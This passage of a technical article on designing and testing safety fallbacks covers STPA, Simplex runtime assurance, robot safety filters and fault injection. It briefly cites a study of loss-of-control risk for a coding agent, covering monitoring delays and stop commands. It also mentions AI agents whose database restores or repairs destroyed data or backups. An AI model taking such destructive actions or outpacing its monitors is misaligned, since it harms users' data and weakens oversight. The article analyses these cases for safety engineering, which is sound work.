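While the car moves, its wheels must turn at matching speeds and its motors must not work harder than the slope requires. The path must stay clear, and the trip must end within a set distance. If any of these conditions fails, the car stops at once, wherever it is.

Before departure, an unknown answer should count as a no, so that the car stays where it is, warns other drivers and calls an assistant. This rule protects a person under the car but leaves passengers exposed in a fast lane, which is the first case in the table. STPA shows this conflict but doesn't settle it, because it gives no probabilities. Waiting a minute is probably the smaller risk on a city street with a 25 mph limit, but it may not be on a motorway, and the designer needs something like the HARA ratings to decide. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262* combines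 the two methods by feeding the hazards that STPA identifies into a HARA.

A fallback can also fail halfway and hand over to another one. Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026) argue in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* that neither HARA nor STPA adequately captures how a system moves from one hazardous state to the next. They add a state machine, a diagram of states and the events that lead from one to another. In their diagram, an evasive manoeuvre that runs out of time leads to a state in which the car only tries to limit the damage. For the pullover, such a diagram would show that "stop at once, wherever it is" can leave the car across two lanes, and that the car needs a way to leave that state too.

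These questions also apply to software. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside a generic AI company. They found that monitoring delays can make an otherwise valid command ineffective, and they question whether a 30-minute delay is acceptable given how fast an agent acts. A command to stop the agent can also cause harm, for instance when the agent is halfway through moving a database.

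### A condition table for any fallback

The results fit into one table, which a team can fill in for any fallback. The example is again the pullover.

| Entry | Question | Pullover after a collision | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What starts it, and what can look the same? | A collision that the software ranks as minor | Recordings of impacts whose location is known |
| Required resources | What must still work? | Steering, brakes, wheels, a view under and beside the car | An FMEA of each item, assuming the collision damaged it |
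| Surroundings | What must be true outside? | Nobody under or near the car; a free path | Trials with dummies in every position |
| End state | Where does it leave everyone? | At the kerb, clear of bicycle lanes | A survey of stopping places |
| Holding time | How long is that tolerable? | Until a crew arrives, say 30 minutes | Arrival times, including those on bad days |
| Exit | Who ends it, after what checks? | An assistant, once someone has inspected the car | A written procedure and records of drills |
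| Simultaneous users | How many can do it at once? | As many as there are free spaces and assistants | A load calculation for the whole fleet |

An entry without evidence is outside the analysed envelope A, however plausible it looks. For an agent that restores a database snapshot, the entry under "surroundings" would be that nobody has written to the database since the snapshot, and the evidence would be the database's log. In the shop example, the log would have contained 600 orders by the time the agent started the restore.

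### Would it have found the known gaps?

Several of the failures described earlier match entries in this table. The San Francisco blackout and the Wuhan stoppage belong under "simultaneous users", and Wuhan also belongs under "end state". Knight Capital's rollback depended on surroundings that no longer existed, because a flag's meaning had changed. At PocketOS, the agent's repair required a backup that the repair itself would not destroy, and nobody had checked that such a backup existed.

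This is weak evidence, because anyone who draws up such a table today knows about these cases. The table has a row for simultaneous users because whole fleets have already been stranded, and anyone who has read about the Cruise crash will think of a person under the car. People who know an outcome overestimate how easily others could have predicted it.

A fair test needs analysts who don't know the outcome. John Thomas described such a test to the US nuclear regulator in *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries* (2018). A control system for a reactor's emergency cooling had caused trouble in operation without any component failing, and analysts using STPA identified the problem in a blind test. One success can't establish a success rate, and Thomas teaches STPA, so he has an interest in its success. The Safe Halt analysis also avoided hindsight, because the team found the blind drift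 by studying the design rather than an accident.

The hindsight objection is also weaker against hazards than against accident scenarios, because the analyst doesn't have to foresee the particular accident. For the Cruise pullover, the analyst would only have needed to recognize that a person can end up under a car and that the software can be wrong about where the car was hit.

A better objection is that the list is too long. A list of 150 unsafe commands will probably include the one that later injures somebody, but also many that never hurt anyone. If a team has time to resolve only 50 and picks them at random, each has a one in three chance of being resolved. Risk ratings help the team choose, but they depend on the same kind of judgement that led people at Cruise to dismiss the regulators' question as far-fetched. The team can at least write down what the software would do in each case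 before discussing how likely that case is.

### What different methods and teams find

Few experiments compare the methods directly. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had 21 students in three groups analyse a train door control, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision warning system. Each group used each method once, on a different system. The third method was fault tree analysis, in which the analyst starts from a known accident and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it.

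| Method | Share of safety requirements | Share of requirement types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 70% | 116 min |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 60% | 94 min |
| Fault tree analysis | 23.1% | 30% | 88 min |

The first column, which the paper calls recall, gives each method's share of the requirements that the three methods produced together, not the share of all real hazards that it found. The three shares add up to exactly 100 per cent, so the count apparently ignored the fact that more than one method can find the same requirement. Per unit of time spent, STPA's lead over FMEA shrinks to about 10 per cent. The range of requirement types is more informative, and STPA covered more than twice as many types as fault trees did. Each figure comes from only three group sessions, all with novices.

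In a 2014 review for the Finnish research centre VTT, Teikari reports that, in some systems, STPA has revealed faults that older methods had missed. Such reports don't usually show how much of the gain came from analysing the system a second time, regardless of the method.

Carlucci and colleagues expect that different analysts working from the same sources would draw different control structures and identify different hazards. They regard this as normal for such methods, which open analysts' judgements to inspection but don't eliminate them. For a fallback, the decisive judgement is often what to include in the diagram. If it shows only one car and one assistant, none of the four questions will lead analysts to consider a queue of 650 cars. Having two teams draw the diagram separately and compare their versions takes little effort and may reveal more than a longer list from one team.

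### Language models as assistants

Because the lists are long and tedious, several groups have tried to produce them with language models. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a free tool for this. Their paper, *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, reports high accuracy on STPA models that engineers made for real projects.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) addresses the risk that a model skips a question. The software creates a slot for each of the four question types under every command, and the model has to fill it or explain why it doesn't apply. With models from five suppliers, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. The paper also lists ways such tools fail without safeguards, such as citing safety standards that don't exist and writing constraints too vague to test. The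 slots ensure an answer for each command on the diagram, but a command that the model left off the diagram gets no slot.

Repeating the query reduces such omissions but does not eliminate them. In *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026), the share of a system's components that a model found in a document rose from 65.6 per cent with one query to 92.1 per cent with four. If each query missed components independently, four would miss 0.344⁴, or 1.4 per cent. They missed 7.9 per cent, more than five times as many, so the analysis also has a common-cause problem, because some components are hard for the model to find however often it is asked.

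Models do much worse at rating hazards. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) tested nine models on cases from a collection of 3,000 industrial HARA entries, all about a car that accelerates or pulls unintentionally. The models almost always named the right people at risk. For the ASIL, the best model scored 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that weights rare and common levels equally. A few simple rules scored 0.171, beating 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

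The models were particularly poor at rating controllability, where the simple rules beat 13 of the 18 combinations. In one case, a pedestrian crosses 33 metres ahead of a car that is already slowing down from 40 km/h. The experts judged this easy to control and assigned ASIL B, but the model chose C3, which led to ASIL D. Overrating a hazard in this way costs money. The models also often underrated hazards, which can remove a hazard from the safety work altogether. They rated as QM 14.9 per cent of the hazards that the experts had rated A, B or C, and 41.0 per cent when the prompt asked them to reason step by step first.

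The benchmark may understate how well the models can reproduce the experts' chain of events, for which they scored at most 0.2 out of 1. In an example that Wu and colleagues print, the expert's answer mentions a downhill road that is missing from the printed scenario. Missing information is less of an excuse for the models' results on the ratings, although the ratings also come from experts who had seen the whole project.

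A team could therefore use a model to propose unsafe commands and missing rows for the condition table, where a bad suggestion wastes a few minutes of reading. The team should not let the model delete rows or decide how well other people can cope with the fallback. How well they can cope depends on distances, speeds and reaction times, and an engineer can calculate it for a braking car.

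## Computing the states from which a fallback works

If a machine moves according to known equations, engineers can calculate the states from which its fallback works. Software on board can continually check that the machine is in one of those states and start the fallback before it leaves them. Engineers call this design runtime assurance and use it for aircraft, vehicles and robots. An AI agent that repairs a database has no equations of motion, so STRATUS relied on an exact undo instead.

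### The Simplex architecture

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. It has four parts:

- a main controller that does the job well but that nobody has verified, such as a neural network;
- a simpler backup controller that engineers have verified;
- a monitor that tracks the state of the machine;
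- a switching rule that decides which controller's commands reach the motors.

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) argues that such designs matter more as controllers come to rely on machine learning. The safety argument doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so a company can retrain a neural-network controller without repeating the proof. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, warns that these designs don't remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

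The other three parts have to work every time. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the main controller. If all four parts run on one computer, a crash disables the backup too, so the crash is a common cause in the sense used earlier. An error in the switching rule is just as serious. A second monitor could check the first, but then something would have to check the second. Advocates of Simplex prefer to keep the switching rule simple enough to verify completely.

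### The recoverable set

Engineers call a state admissible if it breaks no safety limit at that moment. This condition is too weak for a monitor to use. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time.

The monitor needs the recoverable set R, which contains the states from which the backup will keep the machine out of harm:

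R = { x : starting from x under the backup, the state stays admissible at all later times, for every assumed disturbance }

Here x stands for everything about the machine that the equations use, such as its position and speed. A disturbance is anything that pushes the machine off its predicted course, such as wind, a slippery floor or a person's movements.

R is a calculated part of the backup's operating envelope E, and it belongs to the analysed envelope A only while the assumptions behind it hold. Swerving and braking therefore have different recoverable sets, and allowing for more disturbances makes either set smaller.

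The monitor can't wait until the machine reaches the edge of R, because the backup takes time to act. Let τ be the longest time that can pass between a check and the moment when the backup takes effect, if the next check calls for it. The main controller may stay in control only if

every state the machine could reach within τ lies in R.

According to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), a common way to apply this is to shrink R by a margin based on how far the state can change in one time step. The software switches to the fallback as soon as the machine's state leaves the smaller set.

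The designer also has to decide when the main controller gets control back. If the monitor returns control as soon as the danger has passed, the main controller may head for the obstacle again. The two controllers then alternate several times a second, which wears out the brakes and alarms passengers. A latched design keeps the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as a person having looked at the problem.

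### A robot approaching an obstacle

Suppose a robot drives towards a shelf at 2 m/s, and its backup brakes at 1 m/s². The stopping distance is v²/(2b), where v is the speed and b is the deceleration, so the robot needs 2 metres to stop. A naive design would therefore switch to the backup 2 metres from the shelf.

But suppose the monitor checks ten times a second and the brakes need another 0.2 seconds to act, so τ is 0.3 seconds. The main controller is unverified, so the designer has to assume that it does the worst thing possible in that time, which is to accelerate at its maximum of a = 1 m/s². The robot then covers 0.645 metres before it begins to brake, and its speed rises to 2.3 m/s. The backup works only if the distance d to the shelf satisfies

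d > vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)²/2b

The right-hand side is 0.645 + 2.645, or about 3.3 metres. If a wet floor halves the braking, the last term doubles and the total is about 5.9 metres.

| Assumptions | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| Brakes act at once | 2.0 m |
| 0.3 s delay at constant speed | 2.6 m |
| The main controller accelerates during the delay | 3.3 m |
| The floor is also wet | 5.9 m |
| Dry floor, but a person walks towards the robot at 1.5 m/s | 7.2 m |

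The guarantee holds only if the robot can brake as hard as assumed. A robot that assumes a dry floor and switches at 3.3 metres will hit the shelf at 1.6 m/s if the floor is wet. That is about as fast as a robot using the naive rule would hit it on a dry floor in the worst case. The monitor would give no warning, because every check would give the expected result.

The designer could always assume a wet floor, but a robot in a warehouse with six-metre aisles would then hardly ever reach 2 m/s. If the robot's sensors can reliably detect a shelf only from 3 metres away, the formula limits its speed to 1.9 m/s on a dry floor and 1.3 m/s on a wet one.

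For this robot, a line of algebra is enough. Machines with more complicated motion need one of three general methods.

### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function assigns each state a number V, which works like the height of a ball in a bowl. It is zero at the resting state and positive everywhere else. To find recoverable states with it, an engineer

1. chooses a formula for V;
2. proves that V never rises while the backup is in control, whatever the assumed disturbances do;
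3. finds a level c such that every state with V ≤ c is admissible.

Every state with V ≤ c is then recoverable, because V would have to rise above c before the machine could reach a harmful state, and V can't rise while the backup is running.

Hobbs and colleagues work through an example that behaves like a weight on a damped spring. Its position x and velocity v both have to stay between −1 and 1, in suitable units. They use

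V = 1.2x² + 0.2xv + 1.1v²

The spring and damper accelerate the weight by −x − v, so V changes at a rate of −0.2x² − 2v², which is never positive. The states with V ≤ 1 form an ellipse inside the permitted square.

The ellipse covers about 69 per cent of the square. Calculating the weight's actual path from each state in the square shows that the weight stays within the limits from about 94 per cent of them. A monitor that uses the ellipse is safe, but it would intervene unnecessarily in about a quarter of the recoverable states.

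The check is fast because the monitor only has to evaluate one formula, but finding that formula can be difficult. Software can search for one automatically if the equations of motion are polynomials, though this takes a moderate to large amount of computation. For many machines, nobody knows a good V. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the same trade-off for switching rules that engineers calculate in advance. These rules add very little work at run time, but the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the formula behind them.

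### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis works backwards from the harm. In the simplest version, an engineer divides the possible states into small cells and marks each cell that contains a collision or other harm. A program then marks every cell from which the backup could enter a marked cell in the next time step under some assumed disturbance, and repeats this until there are no new cells to mark. The unmarked cells are recoverable.

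A grid calculation can find nearly the whole recoverable set, including irregular parts that an ellipse would leave out. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 steps per variable, the robot's distance and speed need 10,000 cells, while an aircraft described by six variables needs a trillion. The engineers also have to repeat the calculation whenever the robot gets new brakes or a heavier load.

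Another version works forwards and calculates all the states that the machine could reach from its present one. The exact set is hard to calculate, so the software computes a box that contains it. Hobbs and colleagues describe a way to find the box with one simulation of a system that has twice as many variables, which is fast enough to run on board. The box also contains states that the machine can't reach, and if one of them is harmful, the monitor intervenes needlessly.

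### Simulating the backup while the machine runs

The third method never calculates the whole set. At each check, the software asks whether the next state would be recoverable:

1. It predicts the state after one more step of the main controller's command.
2. From there, it simulates the backup for a fixed time.
3. It allows the command if the simulated path stays admissible and ends in a state already known to be safe, such as standing still at a permitted place.

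An aircraft can't stand still in the air, so its safe end state may be a circle that it can fly repeatedly.

Simulation works for complicated machines and changing surroundings because the software needs only the current map and one path. It also lets designers use a backup that nobody has verified. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that checks each proposed backup path before the machine does anything that could require it. If the backup later proposes a bad path, the machine follows the last one that passed. In the paper's simulations, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

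The calculation has to finish before the next check, and its errors grow with the length of the simulated path. A single path also covers only one disturbance. A simulation with a dry floor doesn't show whether the fallback works on a wet one, so the software has to simulate the worst case or a range of cases. The simulation could also miss a thin pole between simulated points, since the robot moves 20 centimetres between points that are 0.1 seconds apart. Finer steps or a buffer around each point would prevent this, but finer steps take more computing time and a buffer needs more space.

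### The F-16's ground collision system

The US Air Force uses the third method in its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which has flown on F-16 fighters since 2014. The pilot is the main controller. The backup is a single manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls until its wings are level, then pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The software continually predicts the path of this manoeuvre and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes within a safety buffer of the ground, the software starts the manoeuvre. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain.

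Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor called "two recover" three times over the radio. At about the third call, Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. This case proves that the system can save a pilot who is unable to respond, but one case is not enough to tell how often it succeeds.

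The requirements for the collision avoidance system were, in order of priority, to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last because pilots can switch the system off, and one pilot said during its development that a single false activation would probably lead them to do so.

To find out what counts as interference, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, they decided that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it would still work, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by then. In the Arizona dive, the aircraft lost more than 900 feet per second on average, or about 1,400 feet in 1.5 seconds.

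The "do no harm" rule limits where the system works. The system must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, when its nose points too far above its direction of flight, or when a part that the system depends on has failed. A faulty navigation unit could make the software roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The "do not interfere" rule also prevents activation during landings. For low flying, the pilot can select a mode with smaller buffers and less protection. The system also needs sufficiently accurate terrain data, and that data doesn't include other aircraft.

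These exclusions make sense because a trained pilot is usually flying the aircraft, and it is reasonable to leave that pilot in control when there is doubt. A robotaxi has no pilot, so if its monitor doesn't intervene because a sensor has failed, the unverified software keeps driving. The designer therefore needs a second fallback for that case.

A machine with several backups also needs a rule for combining them. An aircraft may be able to avoid the ground by climbing and avoid another aircraft by descending, yet have no manoeuvre that avoids both. One solution is a single system that considers only manoeuvres that avoid both dangers. Hobbs and colleagues say this gives better results but costs much more and takes longer to develop. Separate systems are easier to verify, but something has to choose between them. One experimental design deals with the most critical danger first, so the aircraft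 might leave its permitted airspace to avoid the ground.

### Gentler corrections and a battery robot

Simplex switches abruptly from one controller to the other. A newer family of methods instead replaces the main controller's command at each step with the closest safe command. The robot near the shelf then slows down gradually instead of braking fully at the last moment, and the main controller can continue with its task.

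Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) found in a simulation that small corrections may still be a poor fallback (*Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*). OpenVLA, a model that turns images and instructions into movements, controlled a robot arm as it carried objects past a charged battery. A metal object close to both battery terminals could cause a short circuit, so the researchers counted a hazard whenever the object came within 20 millimetres of both. With the terminals at bench height, the arm never came that close, so they raised the terminals into its path. The hazard rates therefore come from a deliberately difficult test.

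A filter predicted the object's position three steps ahead and replaced any movement that would bring it too close. The researchers compared four replacements:

- holding, which cancels the movement;
- retreat, which moves the object away from the terminals;
- barrier projection, which looks for a safe movement close to the one the model wanted;
- sampled search, which tries a fixed list of alternatives and takes the first safe one, starting with those closest to the model's command.

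The table gives the results for a filter that reacts only when the object is about to come close to both terminals. Each row summarises 192 runs.

| Fallback | Tasks completed | Runs with a hazard | Steps on which the filter intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44.8% | 26.9% | – |
| Holding | 14.6% | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Retreat | 42.7% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Barrier projection | 46.9% | 14.1% | 1.7% |
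| Sampled search | 50.0% | 21.9% | 3.5% |

Cao and colleagues report that retreat lowered the hazard rate by about 20 percentage points. The table implies 25, and the difference is probably because they compared matched runs. By either figure, retreat removed most of the hazard and hardly affected the robot's work.

Both of the gentler methods left significantly more hazard than retreat did, and neither completed significantly more tasks. The researchers attribute the extra hazard to small corrections that keep the object near the edge of the forbidden region, where the next movement or a small prediction error can carry it across. With a different rule for detecting the hazard, sampled search had hazards in 35.9 per cent of runs, more than with no filter.

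Holding, the robot's version of stopping in the lane, reduced the number of completed tasks by two thirds and was no safer than retreat. The filter intervened ten times as often with holding as with retreat, which suggests that the arm stopped near the terminals, the model proposed the same movement again, and the filter blocked it again. With a second model and another task, retreat again reduced the hazard but holding did not.

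The study covers one kind of danger, in simulation, and its filter has no formal proof. Retreat works well in the study because the arm has free space to move into. In a crowded cell, or with a person standing behind the arm, moving away might be worse than holding still.

### A ladder of fallbacks

A designer can arrange several fallbacks in order. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) proposes four steps for a robot that has no permitted action left. The robot is supposed to try them in order until one succeeds: brake to a stop, reverse to the last position from which it had a permitted action, search again for a new plan, and call a person. If the paper's assumptions hold, braking always stops the robot, so it would never get past the first step if stopping counted as success. "Success" presumably means that the robot can continue its task.

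A design from a Chinese robotics company keeps learned and verified parts separate. A neural network predicts which of several actions is most likely to succeed, and a fixed set of rules, the shield, removes any action that breaks a limit. One rule applies the switching condition by requiring that the robot can still brake safely after each action. The network can only rank the actions that the shield allows. Another reason to keep the two separate is speed. On the robot's own computer, a decision with the network takes 590 milliseconds, during which a robot moving at 2 m/s travels 1.2 metres. The shield takes 14 milliseconds, during which the robot travels about 3 centimetres.

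The researchers ask developers to report how often each step of the ladder runs, because a robot that stops all the time has few collisions but is useless. Their own results give only one overall rate. The table shows some of these results, with 600 simulated runs per row.

| Design | Tasks completed | Runs with a collision | Runs in which the robot got stuck | Fallback rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
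| No protection | 54% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| Simple collision check | 53% | 11% | 14% | 6% |
| Full shield | 55% | 4% | 17% | 11% |
| Full shield and learned ranking | 62% | 3% | 9% | 8% |

The shield alone prevented most collisions but left the robot stuck more often. With the learned ranking added, the robot got stuck less often and needed fewer fallbacks, though most of that improvement doesn't appear in the collision column.

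Even with the full design, the robot collided in 3 per cent of runs. The paper guarantees that every chosen action passes the shield's checks, which use a model of the robot and its surroundings. The paper lists cases that the model leaves out, such as a transparent obstacle, a load that lengthens the stopping distance, or a person who steps into the way after the check.

### A last resort that nobody checks

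Arbitration graphs also put behaviours in order of preference. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Spieker, Le Large and Lauer, 2024), each component of an automated car's software, such as "change lane left" or "follow lane", proposes a path. A verifier checks the preferred path, and if it is unsafe, the verifier rejects it and the software moves on to the next.

A proposal passes only if it includes a fail-safe path that avoids every place other vehicles could reach under worst-case assumptions. One simulated test used a lane-change component that was deliberately made too optimistic. Without the verifier, the car started to change lanes after 1.9 seconds and collided with a fast vehicle at 5.3 seconds. With the verifier, it stayed in its lane until the other vehicle had passed.

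If the verifier rejects every ordinary behaviour, the car tries to continue its last planned manoeuvre, then to follow the stored fail-safe path, and finally makes an emergency stop. The verifier checks all of these except the emergency stop. Spieker and colleagues reason that the car must always have a command to carry out, and rejecting the last option would leave it with none. They therefore want the stop to be simple and predictable, and to need no knowledge of the surroundings.

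The reasoning is sound, but it means the least examined action runs in the worst situations. The car resorts to the emergency stop when the assumptions behind its fail-safe path have failed, for example because another driver did something the worst-case assumptions didn't cover. As the two-car example showed, a stop that ignores the surroundings can cause a rear-end collision. Even if the car skips the check at run time, engineers can still calculate beforehand which situations the stop is safe in. They could then restrict the car's speed, or its distance from other vehicles, so that it rarely needs the stop in any other situation. The software could also use the verifier to choose between a hard and a gentle stop, and carry out the less bad one if neither passes.

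### When the monitor doesn't know the true state

All these methods assume that the monitor knows where the machine is and what is around it. In a robotaxi, that information comes largely from neural networks that interpret camera and lidar data. If the networks are wrong, even a correctly calculated recoverable set gives the wrong answer. Even if the Cruise car's software had had a complete proof of when it was safe to pull over, it would have applied that proof as if the person were beside the car, when they were actually underneath it.

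Engineers can allow for measurement errors of limited size by having the monitor check that every state consistent with the measurements is recoverable. If the robot's distance reading can be wrong by up to 0.5 metres and its speed reading by up to 0.1 m/s, the robot on the dry floor has to switch to the fallback when the measured distance is about 4.1 metres instead of 3.3.

Errors in some measurements are more dangerous than errors of the same size in others. Cao and colleagues gave wrong measurements to their filter, which used retreat as the fallback. With a rule that keeps the carried object away from each terminal, the hazard rate was 1.6 per cent when all measurements were exact. It rose to 9.4 per cent with errors of typically 20 millimetres in the terminals' positions, and to 12 per cent with errors of only 10 millimetres in the object's size. Position errors can make one terminal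 seem closer and the other farther away, but if the filter underestimates the object's size, both terminals seem farther away than they are. The filter then also intervenes less often, so a low intervention rate can be a sign of bad measurements.

A learned system may also make errors that no margin covers. If the network doesn't detect a glass door, the measured distance is to the wall behind it, and a half-metre margin doesn't help. Developers can measure how often such errors happen, but a proof needs a limit on the size of the error that always holds.

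Statistical methods fall in between. Zhong and colleagues use conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from past errors so that errors in new cases exceed it no more often than a chosen rate, say 1 per cent. A robot that checks its surroundings ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so a 1 per cent rate allows up to 360 bad readings an hour. Most would do no harm, because nothing is near the robot. But the readings are not independent, and a network that misses the glass door once will probably miss it on every check as the robot approaches. The rate also applies only to cases that resemble the past ones. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a new building, different lighting or a modified robot can invalidate it.

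A designer can reduce this dependence by giving the monitor a sensor that measures distance directly, such as radar or ultrasound, which can detect glass that a camera misses. The robot can also compare the braking it commands with the deceleration it measures at every ordinary stop, and assume the floor is wet as soon as the two differ. This comparison would still not reveal a puddle directly in front of the shelf before the robot had to brake on it.

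## Testing fallbacks before deployment

Even when engineers have proved that a fallback works, they have to test whether the real machine meets the proof's assumptions. For online services and AI agents, tests are often the main evidence that a fallback works. Ordinary operation produces evidence slowly because fallbacks are rarely needed. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 drives ten hours a day and needs its fallback once every 10,000 hours, the whole fleet uses a fallback about once a day, usually in mild conditions. Engineers therefore cause emergencies on purpose, in simulation, on a test bench or in the live system.

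### How many uses without a failure are enough

If a fallback fails with probability p each time, independently, the chance that it works n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it fails in less than 1 per cent of uses, the test has to be long enough that a fallback with a 1 per cent failure rate would pass at most 5 per cent of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

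This takes 299 uses without a failure, which the fleet above would need ten months to accumulate. If the engineers decide beforehand to tolerate one failure, they need 473 uses. If they repair the software after a failure, they have to restart the count, because the earlier successes came from a different version.

ISO 21448 applies the same reasoning to distance driven. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a system must drive a distance of −ln(α)/A without a hazardous event to pass, where A is the acceptable rate of such events and α is the accepted chance of passing a system that is too dangerous. The result holds only if the test covers the relevant hazardous scenarios, including unknown ones.

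A fallback may work in one kind of emergency and fail in another, so it needs to be tested in each. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a failure rate is below 1 per cent takes 299 uses without a failure, so showing it separately for twenty kinds of condition takes 5,980. Pooling the conditions and stopping at 299 can miss one in which the fallback always fails. Suppose a self-driving car's pullover always fails when a side camera is broken and it is raining, but works otherwise, and that this combination makes up 0.5 per cent of uses. There is a 22 per cent chance (0.995²⁹⁹) that 299 typical uses don't include it, in which case the fallback passes. It would be true that the pullover fails in less than 1 per cent of all uses, but it would still fail for every car in that condition, and a wet week could make the condition much more common.

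Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) tested software for search-and-rescue drones in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*. In one series of 3,600 simulated flights, they sent a command, such as a pilot's takeover, at varying moments, and 10 flights ended in failure. Pooling all the flights puts the failure rate below 0.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. They then repeated one of the failures, in which the drone ignored a takeover command during take-off. The drone ignored the command in all 20 runs when it came within a second of the start of take-off, in 65 per cent of runs when it came between one and five seconds, and in none when it came later. The developers hadn't known that the command worked only once the flight controller had left its initial mode.

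Testing each condition separately can also reject a good fallback. One that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 74 per cent chance of passing a single test of 299 trials, but only a 0.25 per cent chance of passing all twenty tests at the first attempt. To have a better than even chance of passing them all, it needs a failure rate of about one in 10,000. Engineers can run this many trials in simulation but rarely on a test track, so they have to choose which conditions to repeat there.

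### Injecting faults

Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose and comparing the run with an otherwise identical one without it. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) recommends it for faults too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for. The tester chooses the fault, where it occurs and when it begins, then records whether the trigger fires, which action follows and how the run ends.

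Whether a fault causes a failure can depend on when it is injected. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), the injector waited until a simulated car's safety margin had shrunk from 20 metres to 2, then corrupted the throttle command and caused a crash. Many faults injected at random moments have no effect. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018) ran 5,640 experiments and therefore calculated the share of hazards only among faults that had become active. For a fallback, the equivalent is to count only runs in which the trigger should have fired.

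**Sensors and perception.** A tester can blind a camera or falsify what the perception software reports. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) falsified the reports in simulated crossings of an intersection without traffic lights. The study ran 8,695 crossings with correct information and 9,661 with one of six kinds of error. Missed objects, blind regions, phantom objects, late information and angular drift in the reported positions significantly raised the odds of a collision. Linear drift brought other vehicles closer but did not significantly raise the odds.

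The method works with any sensor, and it covers causes nobody has listed if they produce the same false picture. But it bypasses the sensors' own checks, so it can't show whether the car would have detected the fault. The study measured ordinary driving through one intersection. To test a fallback this way, engineers would also record how often phantom objects cause needless stops and how often missed objects prevent necessary ones.

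**Computers.** On a hardware-in-the-loop bench, the vehicle's real computer drives a simulated car, so a tester can crash a program or overload a processor without endangering anyone. *FaultGene* (2026) estimates that preparing such tests takes 12 hours of manual work for each type of fault, and reports that a language model reduces this to 10 minutes. The saving doesn't include running the tests or checking whether the generated faults are realistic.

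Programs such as NetEm can delay, lose, duplicate or corrupt real network traffic. Testing with a poor connection may reveal more problems than testing with a broken one. If a remotely driven car checks only whether messages arrive, a two-second delay in the video may never trigger the fallback, even though the driver is steering by images that are two seconds old.

**Model outputs and tools.** *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) tests agents by injecting wrong content, late replies and replies in the wrong format. *BT-Agent* (2026) tests robot agents with faults, some of which come with a report of success. For example, the robot is told that it has arrived but is looking from the wrong place.

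An agent that relies on false information in a test has made a mistake, but it has ignored contrary evidence only if it had already received some. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,191 tests in which a tool gave an agent false information, for instance by confirming a change to a flight booking that it hadn't made. In 44 runs, the agent relied on the false information and evidence against it appeared at some point. That evidence came before the agent first used the information in only 17 of those runs, and afterwards in the other 27. Developers need to know when the evidence arrived, because an agent that checks too late needs a different repair from one that disregards what it has read.

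### Scoring the end state

If a test records a success as soon as the fallback starts, the result is weak evidence that the fallback helped. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) compares six safety methods on a simulated car that had to pass checkpoints, avoid restricted zones and reach its goal within a fixed budget. Tsai and Hariri injected faulty commands, such as a route that skipped a checkpoint, and gave each method the same 108 runs. The table shows four of the six methods.

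| Method | Fallbacks per run | Missions completed | Restricted-zone violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44% | 31% |
| Trajectory safety check | 49.6 | 40% | 41% |
| Simplex | 1.4 | 44% | 31% |
| Prediction of the whole mission | 5.4 | 73% | 15% |

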